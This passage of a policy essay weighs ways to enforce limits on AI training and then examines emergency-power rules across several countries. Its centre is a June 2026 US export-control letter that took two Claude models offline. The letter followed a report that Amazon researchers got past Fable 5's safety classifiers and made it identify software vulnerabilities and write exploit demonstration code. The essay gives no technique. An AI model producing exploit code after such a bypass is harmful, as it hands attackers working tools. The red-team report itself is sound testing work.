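The most direct way to keep the threshold from falling is to stop the research that lowers it, as MIRI's treaty would. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict thousands of researchers than monitor everyone. They write that without such restrictions "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous," and that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

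They also worry about sudden jumps. The switch to the Transformer cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of Plan A replies that sudden improvements that work far below frontier scale have been rare. That is true so far, but a limit that has to last for decades gives rare events more time to happen.

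A research ban would restrict speech, because it would have to cover publications and conversations as well as experiments. Barnett points out that it would achieve far less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

Plan A avoids all this by making companies publish their methods, but then an evader gets every improvement for free.

### Ending new open-weight releases

A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap disk. Once a dangerous model is public, a government that wants to stop people from using it has to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett calls verifying that model weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, so nobody could prove that a recall had worked.

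Two more reasons for a ban are that evaders can use an open model permanently as a teacher for distillation, and that its developer cannot add safeguards after release. Astral Codex Ten expects open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models within 6 to 12 months of the essay, and says nobody knows what will happen then.

Unlike a search of people's computers, the ban would restrict liberty by stopping companies from giving away their own work and leaving everyone else dependent on models that a company or government can monitor or switch off. Plan A would make algorithms open instead, so any company with enough compute could rebuild a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. This arrangement would protect against a single censor, but a person without a data centre could not use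 the algorithms to build a private model and would still need the weights.

Plan A would ban all new open-weight training after 2030. Alexander suggests that this may sacrifice less than it seems to, since companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion to train. If so, the ban is also less necessary. Banning only the most dangerous releases, based on tests of what a model can do, would preserve more freedom and still prevent the case Barnett fears most. It would not solve the slower problem of weaker models helping evaders train better ones.

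### Capping or redesigning consumer hardware

Plan A treats a boom in consumer hardware as a risk. If production were on track to reach about twice today's level, governments might cap it with tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both. Alexander expects ordinary growth to reach that point in the mid-2030s. People would not need a licence for a laptop, but laptops might cost more for a while.

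That trigger depends on how much hardware exists. Better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware. At the eight-month rate, Plan A's 5–10% of the world's devices would shrink to about 0.03–0.06% in five years, unless the ceiling rose.

Redesigned chips would have to recognise AI training, which uses much the same arithmetic as games, graphics and scientific work. One option is to let powerful chips run only approved code. Some supporters of a pause say this would change little because iPhones and game consoles already work this way, but people who dislike Apple's rules can buy a different computer. A legal mandate would remove that choice for the most powerful machines and let whoever approved the code decide what those machines could do.

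### Whether total surveillance is decades away

Supporters of a pause often reply that nobody could train a dangerous model at home for decades, perhaps a century, and that governments can stop chips and algorithms from improving long before then. We can test this with the formula. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 7,900 years. The cost would have to halve about 13 times before someone with $40,000 of hardware could finish the run in one year.

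| Research halves the compute every | If chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year | If chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 8 months | 7 years | 9 years |
| 36 months | 18 years | 39 years |
| Never (research stops) | 34 years | Never |

"Decades" is right if research nearly stops, or if a compute cap slows it to the 36-month rate and chips also stop improving. It is wrong at every rate researchers have measured across the whole field. Freezing chip progress alone gives two years if research continues at the eight-month rate, while freezing research alone gives 27 years. The reply is therefore sound only if governments can slow research, and that measure affects speech most directly.

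Supporters of restricting research on training methods think it would require less policing than critics fear. They argue that efficient methods come mostly from laboratories with large budgets, so a government could block investment in this research and the publication of major advances without questioning every student. Nuclear controls work somewhat like this, since physicists can publish on lasers but attract attention if they build a device to enrich uranium. AI research would be harder to control this way, because a small cluster is enough to test many training ideas and far more people want to try them.

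Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A government that starts late therefore has fewer halvings left. Each year of delay uses up 1.5 of the 13 halvings if one occurs every eight months, and more than three at the tenfold annual rate.

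## The June 2026 shutdown of two Claude models under export law

The only government that has switched off frontier models did it with ordinary law, which counts against the objection's third claim, that restraining AI takes exceptional executive power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and within hours the company's two newest models were offline for every customer worldwide.

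The letter restricted who could use two finished models but did not limit Anthropic's development of new ones. Still, the case shows that officials already have considerable power without declaring an emergency, and that little can stop them from using it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous requests.

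According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with officials before release and received their approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted that the order gave the government no way to stop a release.

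According to an administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release after learning of the Amazon report, but failed. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported its terms in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. This requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil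 penalties.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. A narrower shutdown would have required checking the identities of hundreds of millions of people. Similarly, a partial limit on data centres would need more intrusive inspections than a total one.

### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He gave no evidence for this in the letter and did not explain how those services would use them. Others made a fuller case in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According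 to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic answered that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. When it reran the reported tasks, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that no developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

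Anthropic had a strong interest in this result and ran the comparison itself, but the government said little in public to counter it. When a House committee asked in July what the order was based on, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered that it was "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

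Some observers suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for that decision "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. But two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Outsiders could not determine the motive because the government had published no standard that would let them check whether it was treating the two companies alike.

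### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models.

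According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

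Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the government has some bearing on surveillance. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could decide for themselves whether to tell the police about the Canadian gunman. Anthropic had already started keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and some of what it finds there may now go to officials. How much depends on how officials interpret "malicious".

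### How a letter became a ban

Lutnick did not need a new law or a published regulation. The legal route went as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of certain goods, software and technology. BIS runs the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. One section of the Act covers emerging technology that is essential to national security. The text on FindLaw lets the department impose interim controls, for instance by telling a single company that it now needs an export licence.
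3. The regulations contain a similar power. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it may notify a single company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, with no public comment beforehand.
4. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This is a "deemed export".
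5. BIS reviews licence applications under the military intelligence rule with a presumption that it will refuse them, so a requirement to get a licence comes close to a ban.

The government has used "is informed" letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), these letters are often a first step towards public restrictions. Lutnick's letter was much broader because it covered every foreign national. An export control expert told Reuters that it was also the first time the department had used the 2018 Act's power over emerging technology.

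### Why lawyers doubt that using a model is an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back, while the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A foreign employee who handles the weights probably receives technology, but it is far from clear that an ordinary user does.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main reasons for doubt. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access does not count as one. By comparison, showing a foreign national in the US a program's source code, which people can read, can be a deemed export. Handing over the object code, which only a machine runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it.

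BIS had also taken the opposite position on remote access for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power too. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes as authorising BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. The vote does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The bill was still going through Congress at the end of July.

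The government could reply that access amounts to a release because rivals can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained Chinese laboratories do. But the object code rule already allows a laborious way of extracting technology. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably reach that far, but the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute. And Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, without listing forbidden outputs.

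Mayer Brown also points out that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify one. The military intelligence rule fits badly with a worldwide order. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela and covers a further group of embargoed countries, while Lutnick's order shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

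None of this makes the order plainly illegal. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. A judge could have upheld the part about model weights and struck down the part about ordinary users, which would have preserved most customers' access, but no court ruled on the order.

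### What the government did not have to do

The president declared no emergency, and the 2018 Act did not require one. Earlier export laws had expiry dates, and when they lapsed, presidents declared emergencies to keep the controls in force. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

The department also did not publish a standard. Lutnick named no level of capability and no severity of jailbreak that would trigger an order, so other developers could not know whether their next model would trigger one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started to draft a scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A scale like this would have made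 the dispute in June much easier to settle, but it is voluntary and the companies are writing it themselves.

Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and says officials gave it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence decisions, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Act also exempts most export control work from the general federal law on making rules and challenging them in court.

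The order had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter. An expiry date would not have been unusual, since PolicyRisk reports that the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act would end its new powers after ten years unless Congress renewed them.

The case for skipping these procedures is speed. A month of public comment comes too late if a hostile intelligence service can get a weapon out of a public model tonight. Kessler also told the committee that more regulation does not automatically mean more national security. The need for speed is a good reason to let officials act first, but it does not explain why no independent reviewer had to examine the evidence in the 18 days that followed.

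### The Legion suit

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because ground lost in such a fast-moving field could not be regained.

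Legion asked the judge to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which US law partly protects from sanctions.

The order ended a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question, so the government can use the same legal theory again.

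Anthropic was better placed to sue but did not join the case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but it had also just filed confidentially to go public, after a May funding round valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that it relied heavily on federal contracts. A company in that position has good reason to settle quickly, even if it thinks it would win.

### An ordinary power with few checks

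A defender of limits on AI can fairly argue that the system worked. The order lasted 18 days, the models came back with better safeguards, and officials did not take over the company. Officials were also under heavy pressure. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, members of Congress wrote to ask about its legal basis, and European lawmakers complained that Washington held a "kill switch". But none of these people could force Lutnick to lift the order, and he could have kept it in place much longer.

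The power also influences laboratories when the government isn't using it. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that laboratories now understand that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they skip the voluntary review. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the government's review of new models really is after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is part of the answer. The company held back a model after a request, without a letter, so there was nothing for a court to review.

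It is not clear that emergency law would have given Lutnick more power. The main US statute on economic emergencies requires the president to declare an emergency first, and Congress has barred its use against informational materials. The export regulations have a similar exception for widely available software, but the emergency statute's limit does not apply to the 2018 Act.

The shutdown therefore counts against the third claim of the objection, but is little comfort to people who want a limit. A government can stop a frontier model without emergency powers, but the power it uses may have no standard, no deadline and no real chance of a hearing. A limit enforced through letters like Lutnick's would leave each company's fate to one official's judgement, which is most of what critics mean when they warn about concentrated power.

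Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models on the basis of independent assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On the night of the shutdown, the company still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had written into law.

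## How emergencies are declared, confirmed and ended

Commerce Secretary Lutnick shut down two models without a declared emergency, but a president who wanted a wider limit on AI might declare one. The most likely tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions and freeze assets to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least partly from abroad. Critics expect that nobody would ever give up such a power. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the rules for ending an emergency. Some countries let an emergency continue until the legislature votes to end it, while in others it expires unless the legislature extends it.

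According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nine out of ten countries have constitutions that provide for emergencies. The US Constitution has almost nothing on the subject, so Congress wrote the rules into ordinary law.

### The US National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s the Senate set up a committee to study how to end the only emergency that senators knew about, which President Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that the committee found four in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025), the committee had to search the only computerised copy of federal law, at an Air Force facility in Colorado, to find out what powers presidents had in an emergency, and it found more than 470.

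The National Emergencies Act of 1976, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, ended existing emergencies and set rules for new ones. The Act does not define an emergency. The president declares one by publishing a proclamation and sending it to Congress, which does not have to approve it. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

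Congress meant its own vote to be the main check. Under the National Emergencies Act, simple majorities in both houses could at first end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court took that power away in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, by holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only through legislation sent to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

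If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could once end an emergency. Ending one over a veto now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Senator Charles Mathias, who had helped design the procedure, argued in 1985 that little would change in practice, because Congress could express its view just as well by joint resolution and could still withhold money.

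In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The attempts to override him won majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, but not the two thirds they needed.

The House can also block its own members from voting on whether to end an emergency. In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on Canadian goods, and the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, Republican leaders in the House had a rule passed that blocked a vote until February 2026. When the rule expired, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, and Trump was expected to veto the resolution. A Supreme Court ruling ended the tariffs nine days later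 but left the emergencies in force. Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits in March.

By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before the Biden administration planned to end it. The six-month reviews rarely happen. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held two in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no record of another committee discussing whether to end an emergency until 2005.

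That leaves the yearly expiry, which the president can cancel with a notice. The oldest emergency in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981. Trump extended it for another year on 3 November 2026 because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported in September that he had also renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 terrorist attacks.

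The senators had complained about four emergencies, but by February 2019 at least 30 were in force, according to *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which about 50 were still in force. Of the 40 or so that had ended, five lapsed because no president renewed them, Congress ended one, and presidents revoked the rest. In August 2026 Trump declared another with the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), on the same subject as a 2020 emergency that was one of the five to lapse.

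The number of emergencies in force is a poor measure of how much emergency power Americans live under. Most of the fifty are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, arms dealers and drug traffickers. When Healy, an expert on executive power at the Cato Institute, testified to a Senate committee, 39 of the 42 emergencies then in force rested on IEEPA. Presidents had apparently never used nearly 70% of the powers that an emergency would give them.

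The government can still use these powers against people in the United States. In November 2001 the Treasury used IEEPA to freeze the accounts of Garad Jama, an American citizen in Minneapolis who ran a money-transfer business for Somali immigrants. He could not pay rent or buy groceries. He sued, and nine months after the freeze the government took him off its sanctions list for lack of evidence.

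Healy argues that the only remaining check on abuse is the president's self-restraint, which has declined. According to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, presidents from 1981 to early 2025 declared about seven emergencies per four-year term. Trump declared 12 in the first 19 months of his current term. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that he declared an energy emergency while US oil and gas production was at a record high. Justice Robert Jackson expected something like this in 1952, when he wrote that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, *One Emergency After Another*, 2026).

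The obvious reform is to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. Under the bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. A new draft from the Office of Rep. Roy (2026) would still require a vote for renewal. The Cato Institute noted that an earlier version left a large gap by exempting emergencies under IEEPA, the law a president would probably use against AI.

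### Seventeen years of export controls under an emergency

The US system for controlling exports of sensitive technology is the closest precedent for limits on AI. It has depended on a declared emergency for most of the past four decades, although almost nobody wanted it to.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences for "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, such as computers, that also have military uses. The Act had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time because members who wanted more trade could not agree with members who wanted tighter security. Each time the Act lapsed, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the department to keep enforcing the same regulations. According to the Brennan Center, these emergencies lasted two months in 1983, 15 months from March 1984, three years from 1990,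 and almost seven years from 1994.

In late 2000 Congress revived the old Act, but only until 20 August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a new emergency on 17 August, largely because the Act was about to expire. He also cited the danger of giving foreigners unrestricted access to American technology. On 6 September the Senate passed a replacement by 85 votes to 14, but the House never voted on it.

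Bush, Obama and Trump had renewed the 2001 emergency every August for 17 years when the Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018. By then, an export-control emergency had been in force for about 28 of the 35 years since October 1983. The 2001 emergency continued after the new Act, and Trump renewed it in August 2025 because Congress had left a few sanctions provisions of the old Act out of the new one.

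This case supports the fear that emergency powers last, but gives much less support to the fear that they grow. Exporters applied to the same department for the same licences under the same rulebook. Enforcement was weaker in some ways. The department's agents lost their police powers when the Act lapsed and had to work as deputy US marshals, and for years the maximum fines were lower. Commerce officials repeatedly asked Congress for a proper statute.

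The government also loosened its limit on computers during this time. It measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of today's thresholds for AI chips. In January 2002 Bush raised the level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000, because ordinary machines were getting close to the old limit. An H100 is thousands of times faster than a machine at either limit. As hardware got cheaper, the government stopped requiring licences for slower machines instead of having inspectors watch more people.

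A limit on AI might not follow this pattern. Officials raised the computer threshold because they thought it pointless to control a machine that anyone could buy, and because manufacturers wanted the sales. A limit that holds AI below a fixed capability, however, has to tighten as training gets cheaper. The precedent shows that officials can stop controlling a technology when control becomes impractical, but supporters of a permanent limit on AI would not want them to.

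Congress put an expiry date in the 1979 Act so that it would have to review the controls. After the Act lapsed, the executive kept the controls running under IEEPA for 17 years without a vote on whether they should continue. Congress then replaced the Act with a statute that has no expiry date, which Lutnick used in June 2026. An expiry date on an AI law could fail in the same way if IEEPA remained available as a substitute. To prevent this, the law would have to bar presidents from using emergency powers to continue the limit after it lapses.

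### Canada and South Africa

In 1988, Canada replaced its War Measures Act with a stricter law, the Emergencies Act, because of how the old one had worked. During a kidnapping crisis in Quebec in 1970, the government had used the War Measures Act to arrest nearly 500 people without charge, most of whom were never prosecuted.

Under the new Act the cabinet may declare an emergency only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation. It must ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration within seven sitting days, and the declaration ends if either house votes against it. A public order emergency, the kind meant for serious threats to security, expires after 30 days unless Parliament extends it. The government must open a public inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry must report to Parliament within a year.

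Prime Minister Justin Trudeau became the first to use the Act on 14 February 2022, when truck drivers protesting against COVID-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government told banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part, without a court order. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau revoked it on 23 February, after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. He later had to testify under oath at the inquiry, which concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the legal test, although the courts later disagreed.

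Healy cites Canada as a warning because the government cut protesters off from their own money without due process. That is a fair criticism of the first days. But Canada's emergency was much shorter by comparison, and the government knew from the start that it had at most 30 days, would have to win a vote and would face an inquiry.

The US does not require other laws to be inadequate before it declares an emergency. If it did, the June shutdown would be evidence against declaring one over AI, because export law was enough.

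South Africa's rule is stricter still. The apartheid government ruled by emergency decree through most of the late 1980s, renewing the decrees each year. The 1996 constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 of 400), and every later one needs 60% (240). Courts may decide whether the declaration and each extension are valid, and the constitution lists rights that no emergency can suspend.

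No South African government has ever used this power. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act of 2002. It used that law to impose one of the world's strictest lockdowns, including a curfew and a ban on selling alcohol. A minister can extend a state of disaster by a month at a time without a vote in Parliament, and ministers did so until April 2022.

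Nobody declared an emergency under the South African constitution, as its drafters intended, but the constitution did not stop the government from ruling by regulation for two years. Strict rules for emergencies protect people only if ordinary statutes are also strict. American export law has the same weakness because it contains few checks.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, took the South African idea further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He worried that each terrorist attack would lead to new permanent restrictions, and wanted a temporary power that governments could use instead. The executive would act alone for a week or so. The emergency would then end unless the legislature voted to continue it for about two months, and each extension would need a larger majority than the one before.

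In the US Congress, if everyone voted, the numbers would be:

| Period | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Votes that end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 51% | 218 | 51 | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
| Months 3–4 | 60% | 261 | 60 | 175 or 41 |
| Months 5–6 | 70% | 305 | 70 | 131 or 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 80 | 88 or 21 |

After six months, 21 senators could end an emergency. Under the present Act, 66 senators are not enough if the president resists.

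Past votes give an idea of how Ackerman's rule would work. Only 211 of the 430 US representatives who voted in February 2026 wanted to keep the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, so it would have failed at the first stage. Canada's own emergency declaration won 55% in the House of Commons, which would have carried it for two months but not four. After the attacks of September 2001, the US House authorised military force by 420 votes to 1. The rule would hardly restrain a government in the first weeks after a disaster. It is meant to restrain governments later, when fear has faded but they still want the power. These comparisons are rough, because members might vote differently if their vote decided the matter.

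The rule has a serious drawback for AI. To keep a limit in place for ten years, Congress would have to approve it 60 times, 57 of them by an 80% majority. Even if supporters had a 95% chance of winning each of those 57 votes, their chance of winning them all would be 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. AI companies could end the limit by persuading 21 senators to oppose it in one of those votes. Ackerman designed the rule for a crisis that passes, but many supporters of a limit think the danger from AI will grow. A limit could start under a rule like Ackerman's for the months it took Congress to write an ordinary law, but it could not depend on that rule for long.

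### When the executive fights back

All these rules depend on the legislature being able to meet and the executive accepting its decision. In Germany's Weimar Republic, the president did not have to accept it. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let him take "necessary measures", including suspending basic rights, to restore public order. He had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, which could cancel the measures by a simple majority. On paper, this was a stronger check than the US Congress has today.

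But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get a budget through, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to cancel the decree. Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and issued a revised version while no parliament was sitting. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

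After that the moderate parties tolerated the decrees because they feared another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws and Hindenburg issued around 60 emergency decrees. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and after the Reichstag building burned down a month later, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

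Critics of emergency powers are right to cite this case, though Article 48 was not the only cause. Germany was in a depression, and by July 1932 parties that opposed the republic held a majority of the seats. Such a parliament might not have defended itself under any rules. But the specific mistake was to let the president dissolve the legislature that was supposed to check him.

Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it, which means 151 of 300. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. The army banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and sent soldiers to its building. Members climbed fences to get in while their staff blocked the doors with furniture. At about 1 am, 190 members voted, all of them to end martial law, including 18 from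 Yoon's own party. Yoon gave way at about 4:30 am. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

The vote worked because it needed only a simple majority, the president could not veto it, and the rule was clear about what had to happen next. It still came close to failing. Special forces broke windows to get into the building, and a commander later testified that Yoon had ordered the removal of the members inside. If the soldiers had moved an hour faster, there might have been no quorum. A legislature that could meet remotely in such a case would be harder to stop.

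| Rules | Who declares | Vote needed to continue | Time limit | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | None | One year, which the president can renew | President, or two thirds of Congress over a veto |
| Canada, public order | Cabinet | Majority in both houses | 30 days | Cabinet, or either house |
| South Africa | President | Majority, then 60% | 21 days, then up to three months at a time | President, National Assembly or courts |
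| Ackerman | Executive | 51%, 60%, 70%, then 80% | About a week, then two months at a time | Executive, or a shrinking minority of the legislature |
| South Korea, martial law | President | None | None | President, or a majority of the Assembly |
| Weimar Germany | President | None | None | President, or a majority of a Reichstag that the president could dissolve |

### Evidence from many countries

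Individual cases can support almost any view of emergency powers, so a few researchers have looked for patterns across countries. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency.

This is a relative increase, and most democracies do not decline in most years. If the risk of decline in an ordinary year were 4%, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%.

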